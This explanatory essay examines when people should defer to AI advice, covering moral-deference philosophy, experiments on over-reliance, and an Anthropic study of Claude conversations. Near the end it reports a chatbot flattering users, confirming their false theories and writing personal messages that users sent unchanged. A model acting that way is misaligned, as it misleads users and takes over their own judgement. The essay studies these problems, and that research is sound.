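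Perhaps moral deference seems suspicious because nobody can check a moral adviser's record the way a hospital can check survival forecasts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that it resembles deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. Deferring to a machine that was clearly better at moral questions might then not seem odd, but somebody would first have to show that it was better. Researchers can test whether a program is consistent, or whether it raises considerations that people recognise as important once they hear them. Such tests provide useful evidence, but it is much weaker than a record of correct forecasts.

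Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that even perfectly reliable moral advice would be no substitute for *moral understanding*, which includes being able to explain in one's own words why an act is right and to apply the same reasons to new cases. Suppose the program correctly tells Ruth that she may choose radiotherapy, and then a new scan shows that it gives her only a 30% chance of survival. If she understood why the choice was permissible before, she can consider whether those reasons still hold. If she merely accepted the verdict, she has to ask again, and she can justify her choice to her husband's children only by telling them to trust the program.

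David Enoch defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) by arguing that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong. If Ruth knows that fear makes her selfish and that a friend judges such questions better, her husband bears part of the risk when she insists on working out the answer herself. This is a strong reply when a mistake would hurt other people. But Ruth would need good evidence that her adviser is more reliable than she is, which is easier to get about an old friend than about a new program.

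Zagzebski takes a middle position. She thinks people can reasonably adopt moral beliefs on authority but can't acquire moral understanding that way, although others can help them reach it. If Ruth asks the program for arguments and one convinces her, she is no longer simply deferring. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, Baril defends self-reliance more strongly, suggesting that working out one's own moral beliefs may be part of living well. If so, Ruth might have reason to think for herself about her duties even if she made more mistakes.

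### An adviser that uses the patient's own principles

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a machine that would give moral advice without imposing its designers' morality. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018) starts from the *ideal observer*, which the philosopher Roderick Firth imagined as someone who knows all the relevant facts and judges them impartially, calmly and consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would also be impartial, calm and consistent, but it would work from the user's own principles. Ruth's consultation might go like this:

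1. She describes her principles, for example that she must not abandon her husband, but need not give up everything she enjoys for him.
2. The adviser collects relevant facts, such as the survival forecasts, what care her husband could get without her, and how well people can speak after the operation.
3. It points out inconsistencies. She may think that a friend in her position could rightly choose radiotherapy, but that it would be selfish to do so herself.
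4. It tells her which treatment best fits her principles, and she decides whether to follow the advice.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such an adviser would increase people's autonomy by helping them act on their values. This is plausible for someone whose values are clear but who lacks information or overlooks a contradiction.

It is less plausible for someone whose values are bad. A cruel person could use the adviser to become more consistently cruel. Designers could exclude some principles, but they would then be imposing part of their own morality after all, though doing so may well be justified.

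People may also have no settled value of *v* for the adviser to discover. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. When the figures were given as chances of surviving, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% when the same figures were given as chances of dying. Ruth's adviser could therefore influence her answer just by how it worded the question. It could ask both ways and show her any difference, but she would still have to decide which answer to keep.

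Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that the user has too little to do once she has supplied her principles. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they propose a program that questions people's reasoning instead of giving them a verdict. Such a program would better support the understanding that Hills values, but it would also demand more effort, which may be hard for a patient who has just learned she has cancer.

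### What each view lets Ruth hand over

| | The forecast | The weighing |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardwig** | Yes, to a source she has good reason to believe | Outside his argument |
| **Raz** | Yes, if she would do better by following it | Only if the program knows her reasons better, and deciding for herself matters less |
| **Zagzebski** | Yes, and it replaces her own estimate | She can adopt moral beliefs, but not understanding |
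| **Lange** | Yes by default, with four exceptions | Outside his argument |
| **Hills** | Yes | She can take advice, but should grasp the reasons herself |
| **Giubilini and Savulescu** | Yes | The adviser applies the principles, but she supplies them |

None of these views lets Ruth hand over responsibility for the choice. The developer should answer for the quality of the forecast, and the hospital for choosing the program, but the decision to follow it is still hers. If her husband's children ask why she chose surgery, she would need to explain why she followed the program's recommendation, not just that it recommended surgery.

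Being responsible doesn't mean that she is to blame if things go badly. If she relies on a well-tested forecast and dies anyway, she has made no mistake. If the developer hid a defect in the program, the developer is to blame. She also doesn't have to decide alone, and a patient may have good reasons to ask her doctor to choose for her. But she should know that the doctor, or the program, will have to put some value on her voice.

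### Costs that a good record leaves out

Even if Ruth and every other patient do well by following the program, a society in which everyone follows such programs could lose something that does not show up in any individual's results.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), Shannon Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills through practice, much as they do practical ones. Someone who cares for a sick relative can learn to be patient and to notice what another person needs. If machines take over such work, people may not develop these abilities. The trials described earlier found that AI can interfere with learning mathematics and programming, but they didn't test moral judgement, so Vallor's argument rests mainly on analogy.

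The best reply is that machines can also give people more practice, by raising moral questions they would have missed. Vallor herself thinks technology could improve moral skills as well as weaken them. The danger probably comes more from small, frequent decisions than from rare ones like Ruth's. If she asks a chatbot every week how honest to be with a friend, she loses far more practice than if she takes advice about cancer once.

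Another problem arises when many people rely on the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using two companies that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use a shared algorithm or its own human evaluator. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, the companies can make worse hires overall when both use it than if each used its own evaluator. This is because a company that chooses after its rival gets a fresh assessment of the remaining applicants from its own evaluator, but only the next name on the same list from the shared algorithm. Yet each company may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does.

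Medical second opinions can have a similar problem. Suppose each doctor recommends the wrong treatment 10% of the time, independently of the others, while a program does so 5% of the time.

| | Each adviser is wrong | Both advisers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Two independent doctors** | 10% | 1% |
| **Two doctors who both follow the program** | 5% | 5% |

If Ruth asks two independent doctors and goes to a third when they disagree, she ends up with the wrong treatment 2.8% of the time. That is a lower error rate than the program's, even though each doctor alone is twice as likely to be wrong as the program. Real doctors often make the same mistakes, because they had similar training and find the same cases hard, so the true advantage would be smaller.

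One reply is that developers can correct a shared error everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of doctors takes much longer. Patients could also consult several different models, but this helps less than one might expect, because the models may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A very accurate shared model could still be better than a variety of poor advisers, so the case for variety is strongest when the shared model is only slightly better than the advisers it would replace.

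The largest possible harm is that institutions could stop serving people's interests, even if no machine malfunctions or tries to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Machines could remove that need by taking over those roles. For example, nurses at Ruth's hospital could refuse to cooperate if it tried to save money by giving patients too little pain relief, but they would lose that power if machines replaced them. Each replacement may still be sensible on its own, and anyone who holds back may lose out to competitors.

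Critics can reply that people don't lose all influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners vote and own property, and governments spend a great deal on them. AI could also give ordinary people more influence, for example by helping Ruth understand her hospital's budget and make a complaint. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic, cultural and political power affect one another, so institutions that no longer need people could weaken the laws that protect them.

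This argument is hard to test because every society so far has needed most of its people. A patient who relies on a survival forecast adds almost nothing to the danger. It matters much more who replaces the staff, officials and soldiers who can currently refuse to carry out a harmful policy.

### When following a machine is reasonable

Despite disagreeing, several of these views support similar conditions for deference. One is that the machine should have a known record on similar cases. Raz and Zagzebski need this record to compare the program with Ruth's own judgement, and Lange needs it to tell whether Ruth's case falls within the tested area. Ideally, Ruth could see that about 70% of patients her age with similar tumours and a 70% survival forecast did survive. Nobody can give her a comparable record for advice about what she owes her husband, so she should be much slower to accept that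 advice without understanding it.

The program should also serve her interests. This follows from Hardwig's warning about experts with a stake in the outcome, and from Giubilini and Savulescu's demand for impartiality. A program can forecast survival accurately and still steer her towards the treatment that earns the hospital more, for instance by describing that treatment's risk as a chance of surviving and the other's as a chance of dying.

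Somebody must be able to notice when the program fails. Lange's standard includes continuing checks as well as high accuracy, and he thinks few current AI systems meet it, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Ruth can't do these checks herself, because she will have only one outcome and never learn what the other treatment would have done. The hospital has to compare forecasts with results across many patients and look for errors that affect particular groups.

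Finally, Ruth must be free to stop following the program. Lange makes deference conditional for this reason, and Giubilini and Savulescu leave the final decision to the user. But a right to refuse is of little use without an alternative, and if every doctor in her city depends on the same program, she will have nobody else to ask for a forecast.

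## Which designs help people tell good AI advice from bad?

The freedom to reject a machine's advice is most useful to people who can tell when the advice is wrong. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations, sources, warnings and compulsory pauses, or by having the AI give less advice. These changes often affect how much advice people follow, but it is much harder to get people to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

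The insurance clerk from earlier, whose program is right on 80 of 100 claims, shows the difference. Suppose her employer tries three new screens.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current screen** | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 |
| **Screen that makes her more cautious** | 62 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 72 |
| **Screen that makes her more trusting** | 78 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 |
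| **Screen that helps her spot mistakes** | 74 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86 |

Neither the cautious screen nor the trusting screen helps her see which recommendations are wrong. With the current screen she follows 87.5% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. The cautious screen lowers both shares by 10 points and the trusting screen raises both by 10, so the gap stays the same. But the cautious screen reduces over-reliance and the trusting screen makes her more accurate, so an employer who looked at only one of those results could call either screen a success. Only the last screen widens the gap, to 52.5 points.

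A fair test of a design therefore has to report both how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Shaw and Nave widened the gap between the two by paying people for correct answers and telling them at once whether they were right, but people don't get such quick feedback on many decisions.

### Showing how the AI reached its answer

In the used-car experiment described earlier, Mishra and colleagues tested whether people judge advice better when they can see more of the basis for it. The AI rated each asking price as reasonable or too high. Some participants saw only that rating. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate ratings based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or both.

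Overall, participants were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. But someone who overrode the same number of recommendations at random would have been right only about 60% of the time, so participants' ability to pick out bad advice added about four percentage points to their accuracy.

The fullest display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, which looks like progress until we compare the two shares.

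| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict only** | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| **Separate verdicts and explanations too** | 77% | 65% | 13 points |

When an AI is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, following it one percentage point more often adds half a point to accuracy, even if people pick the extra cases at random. Participants with the fullest display followed the AI 9.2 points more often, which would account for 4.6 of the 5.1 points of accuracy they gained. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, the same display would probably have made them less accurate.

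When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them increased the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but it also reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Agreement might suggest that the advice is right in other settings, but both verdicts came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

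Explanations may also have opposing effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI that either did or did not explain its advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with adopting fewer wrong recommendations. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so the evidence that the attitudes caused the errors is only correlational.

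Many chatbots now display their reasoning as they work, which might help readers find mistakes in it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and the formula for correct decisions gave personality fit the most weight. Participants could work out roughly how the scores mattered from ten past decisions.

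For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI saw the score for personality fit. For the next 20, participants saw it and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which came with short reasoning, long reasoning or none.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
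| **Agreed with the AI when both had the same information** | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| **Agreed with the AI when people knew more** | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| **Accuracy gained from knowing more** | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra score well. But people who saw the reasoning deferred to the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Short reasoning had about the same effect as long reasoning.

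The last row of the table may overstate the harm. Displayed reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when deferring to the AI was sensible. They would therefore have gained less from the extra score even if they had ended up equally accurate. The higher agreement in the second row is clearer evidence that the reasoning persuaded people when it shouldn't have.

### Giving people something to check

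The explanations in the used-car experiment described the AI's assessment of a car but gave buyers no new evidence about the car itself. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues helps explain why this matters. According to the summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain, so explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

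Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with AI advice. If an AI highlights a path through a hard maze, a person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than solving the maze. But if an AI explains that a car's price is fair for its age and mileage, the buyer can check this only by redoing the valuation. In the earlier rule for deciding when to check, an explanation like the highlighted path lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

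Links to sources can also make advice easier to check. Welzel and Vincent describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suggest that the names of credible sources may have influenced people more than the contents did.

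Warren and colleagues therefore removed the source names and put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI was right on half of them. For each claim, participants could open two documents, and they could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

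| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| **Explanation of the verdict** | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| **Explanation of the AI's certainty** | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The type of explanation made no reliable difference. People who got an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one), apparently because the explanation served as a summary.

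The gaps are about three times as wide as in the used-car experiment, which fits the idea that evidence helps people more than accounts of the AI's thinking. But the tasks were very different, and asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite verdict. Because everyone could open the evidence, the study can't show how much worse people would have done without it. People can also misjudge evidence, as when some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that an anonymous document was credible.

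### Making people think before they accept

People may not check advice even when they can. A *cognitive forcing function* is a fethat interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people answer before they see the AI's answer, or by making them wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

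A fall in over-reliance could mean that people became better at spotting mistakes or only more cautious. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that a pause is enough to make people better at spotting mistakes. Mishra and colleagues made everyone wait at least 20 seconds before judging each car, and participants still overrode far more right advice than wrong. In the hiring experiment, the displayed reasoning still swayed people who had already made their own decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did no better when they diagnosed the patient before seeing the AI's analysis than when they saw the analysis first.

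Deciding first is useful because it leaves a record of what the person thought. A doctor who wrote down "pneumonia" before the AI suggested heart failure can see that she has changed her mind and ask why. But she still needs a way to tell which answer is better.

### Warnings about mistakes

The easiest way to make people think is to warn them that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a warning in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours.

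In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, some read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong.

| | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (20% wrong)** | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| **Second experiment (general warning)** | 17% | about 30% | not tested |
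| **Third experiment (same general warning)** | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warning seems to have helped participants tell good advice from bad. Warned participants rejected more of the wrong advice and did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right. Because the task was easy, the warning only had to get them to look. Another group, which read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, misclassified 20% of these samples. Its error rate was not reliably different from either of the other groups', although it had received the same information as the warned group, worded more reassuringly.

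The general warning that seemed to work in the second experiment did very little in the third. Most participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Even so, people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it.

Vicente and Matute also had everyone classify more samples afterwards without the AI. In the third experiment, people they had warned misclassified 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% of those they hadn't warned and 6% of those who had never had the AI. The researchers conclude that the warning helped stop people adopting the AI's bias as their own, since the warned group no longer differed reliably from people who had never used the AI. But the warned group didn't differ reliably from the unwarned group either, so the evidence for this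 benefit is thin.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false statements by AI, and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

More specific warnings seem promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. If the clerk knows that her program often misjudges claims for water damage, she can check those and accept most of the others. A general warning that the program can make mistakes wouldn't help her choose which claims to check. But somebody has to find the pattern before they can warn her about it, and an updated model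 may fail on different kinds of cases.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in one experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer to each, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some got ordinary advice, and the others got one of these versions:

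- *A disclaimer.* Each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.
- *Uncertainty highlighting.* The screen marked words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote, with a stronger red for the least likely ones.
- *An implicit answer.* The advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of a calculation, so people had to work out the answer themselves.

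To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers divided the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both at the same rate. But the ratio can also rise when people become more cautious about all advice. The insurance clerk's ratio would rise from 1.46 with the current screen to 1.55 with the cautious one, even though she would make six fewer correct decisions.

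On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers made people better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was wrong. People also seemed to follow right advice somewhat less with these designs, though that could have been chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, by leading people to follow a larger share of the right advice and a smaller share of the wrong advice.

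None of the designs improved appropriate reliance in the jar task, and none made people's final answers reliably more accurate in either task. With three designs and two tasks, one success could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also expect that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it. Across all versions of the advice, participants got 36% of the logic questions right before the advice and 46% after it. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

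Highlighting may have failed partly because it marks uncertainty about which word to use rather than whether the claim is true. A model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities even though both express the same fact, and it can give a false number a high probability. A statement about the whole answer, such as "I'm not sure, but...", is easier to understand. Welzel and Vincent cite evidence that such statements can reduce over-reliance on wrong answers, depending on how the AI phrases them.

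Any such signal also has to be accurate. The fact-checking participants used 63% of the verdicts the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. The researchers had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so participants could not use it to judge which to believe. An AI whose stated certainty matched its accuracy could have helped them.

### Giving less advice

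An AI can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. If the clerk's program gave no recommendation on 25 of the 100 claims, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, 70 of its remaining 75 recommendations would be right. That would raise its accuracy from 80% to 93%. The clerk would have less bad advice to catch, but she would have to decide the 25 hardest claims without help.

She might also respond differently to the advice that remained. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues' *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI gave some people advice on every decision, but showed others the message "No advice available" on two randomly chosen ones. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

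Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 53% of responses followed the advice when the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% when it had always advised. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could have been chance. The self-rated experts had started out about equally receptive in both groups, but those who got advice every time seem to have tired of it.

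Wolczynski and colleagues think evaluating constant advice wears experts down. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. We also can't tell from the experiment whether abstaining helps people spot mistakes, because the AI's advice was always sound. And since it abstained at random, people couldn't infer from an abstention how hard a question was.

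A system can also alert people to an important decision without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. They also played some games without help.

Recommendations and alerts both led to better play than no help. Recommendations improved the immediate move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, and struggled to regain their rhythm. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but they also improved later moves, apparently because players had to think about the position for themselves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from an alert alone, while novices got less.

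The chess AI's recommendations were almost always right, so we can't tell from the study whether alerts help people reject bad ones. An alert on its own contains no recommendation, so people can't accept a bad one. But they can still rely on alerts too much, as the medical students did when they missed unsafe drugs that their prescribing software had failed to flag. Alerts also suit a chess player better than a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction immediately.

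### Costs, and what happens at work

Designs that make people think take time. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues needed significantly longer to process implicit answers than ordinary advice. A 30-second pause before each of 200 decisions would add 100 minutes to a working day, and if the AI is nearly always right, people would spend almost all of that time on advice they should accept. It makes more sense to require a pause only where a mistake would be serious or the AI is known to be weak.

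People may also resist the designs that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it made their decisions less accurate. An employer who chooses software by asking staff what they like could easily pick the product that does least to make them check the AI's advice.

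Forced pauses were most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking, and alerts were most helpful to strong chess players. These designs depend on people having the skill and motivation to use the extra thought well. A beginner may benefit more from a recommendation with evidence that is easy to check, and an expert may prefer an AI that intervenes only occasionally.

Nearly all of these findings come from people who used an unfamiliar system for a single short session. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people check and rely on organisations' chatbots in real settings. The limited workplace evidence suggests that busy professionals may respond to demanding designs by ignoring the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of three radiology departments, in two of which radiologists stopped using AI recommendations because they were too burdensome to evaluate. They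 also cite research showing that clinicians accept hospital alerts much less often when there are too many. A design that succeeds in a 15-minute experiment because it demands attention could fail in a clinic for the same reason.

A good test at work would randomly assign two screen designs and compare how often people follow right and wrong advice with each. Such a test is difficult because good AI systems make few mistakes. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of wrong advice that people follow, an employer would need roughly 100 AI mistakes with each screen. If the AI errs once in 100 cases, that means about 10,000 cases per screen, and somebody would have to find out which recommendations were wrong. Planting mistakes would be quicker, but a hospital could do that safely only with simulated patients.

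## How should an AI assistant treat a user who defers to it?

Better screens mostly help people who are willing to check the advice they get, but many people who ask a chatbot about their private lives would rather be told what to do. The way the chatbot replies then affects how much of the decision they hand over.

### What people hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was examining its own product. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from their own judgement:

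- *Reality distortion.* The person comes to believe something false, for instance because Claude agrees that their colleagues are spying on them.
- *Value judgement distortion.* The person adopts Claude's view of what is right or important in place of their own.
- *Action distortion.* The person hands over an action that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

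Language models did most of the reading to protect users' privacy. One model screened out conversations where the problem was very unlikely, such as most requests for help with code. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild action distortion, while leaving many decisions in different areas of life to Claude counts as severe. The table shows the rates Anthropic published with the study.

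| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reality distortion** | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgement distortion** | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Action distortion** | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the rarest kind of distortion at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. Few people let Claude run their lives, but a fair number let it make an important decision for them. Even severe cases add up because so many people use chatbots. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion.

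These figures are rough. In a test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. The screening erred in the other direction by discarding slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

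The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the figures contained a good deal of error. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. The overall rate was low because about 40% of all conversations involved software.

In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. People seemed to send the messages almost unchanged, then came straight back for the next one. Others sent Claude's drafts to partners, former partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

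Claude rarely had to push users to defer to it. They typically asked for a script or a verdict and accepted what they got. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along with it.

### Potential harm and actual harm

The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a patient who depends on a doctor for medicine and for an understanding of their own illness. The potential for harm exists even if the doctor is excellent. Similarly, it exists when someone sends a message that Claude wrote, even though the message may say exactly what they meant.

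Signs of actual harm were less common. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. The researchers think the true rates are higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. They may be right, but the study has no comparison group. Many people regret messages to a former partner that they wrote without help, so some of this regret would probably have occurred without Claude.

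Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. By the study's definition, deference is harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values. Losing a skill counts as harm only if the person needs it to see their situation accurately or to act on what they care about.

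### Why did the rate rise?

The researchers also looked for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before. But if they were the only cause, the rate should have jumped at once, and instead it rose over several months. Anthropic also reports that its newer models have generally been less prone to flattery, which makes it harder to blame the models alone. People talked more about relationships and other risky topics, but the rate rose within those topics too.

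The people who gave feedback may also have changed. More of them seemed to be in distress, perhaps because vulnerable people had started using the feedback buttons more or because users had become more comfortable discussing their troubles.

Better models could have raised the rate without any change in how people used Claude for personal advice. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations, including 300 who are complaining about broken code and 20 whose conversations had potential for distortion. The rate is 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, only 800 ratings remain, and the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of them. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

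### Training on approval

Ratings also matter because developers use human feedback to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare or rate replies, and developers use their judgements to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which replies people will like. They then train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly.

People often seem to like replies that take over their judgement. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval ratings are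 therefore least useful as a warning when users don't realise they have been misled.

The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer such replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, few users rate anything, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. To examine the effect of training more directly, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Opus 4.5 then classified every answer as disempowering or not.

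The test works by letting the preference model choose the best of *N* answers. Suppose a share *d* of the answers are disempowering. The chance that the chosen answer is disempowering depends on what the preference model likes:

- If it is indifferent, the chance is *d*, however many answers it sees.
- If it always avoids disempowering answers when it can, the chance is *d*ᴺ, because it picks one only when there is nothing else.
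- If it always picks a disempowering answer when it can, the chance is 1 − (1 − *d*)ᴺ.

With *d* at 40% and four answers to choose from, these chances are 40%, about 3% and about 87%. In the experiment, giving the real preference model more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. It sometimes chose a disempowering answer over an available alternative, but showed no strong preference either way. Training with this model would therefore probably leave the behaviour roughly as it was, and a developer who wanted less of it would have to target the behaviour directly.

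Opus sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on such classifications might keep giving the same verdicts and only add a polite phrase at the end.

### Flattery and dependence

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than be accurate. It was the most common way that reality distortion arose in the Claude conversations. Claude would respond to a user's theory with words like "CONFIRMED", the user would add to the theory, and Claude would confirm the addition too.

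Unlike an observational study, an experiment can show what flattery does to people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The evidence for dependence is this willingness to use the model again, which is much weaker than being unable to cope without it.

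Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, because a chatbot can replace a user's judgement without flattering him. This happens, for example, if it bluntly tells a man that his marriage is failing because of him and he accepts the verdict without thinking.

HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark that Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether assistants ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values, among other things. Models of that time showed low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of values, so a high total score can hide a serious weakness. Developers have since replaced the models it ranked.

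### What developers ask of their models

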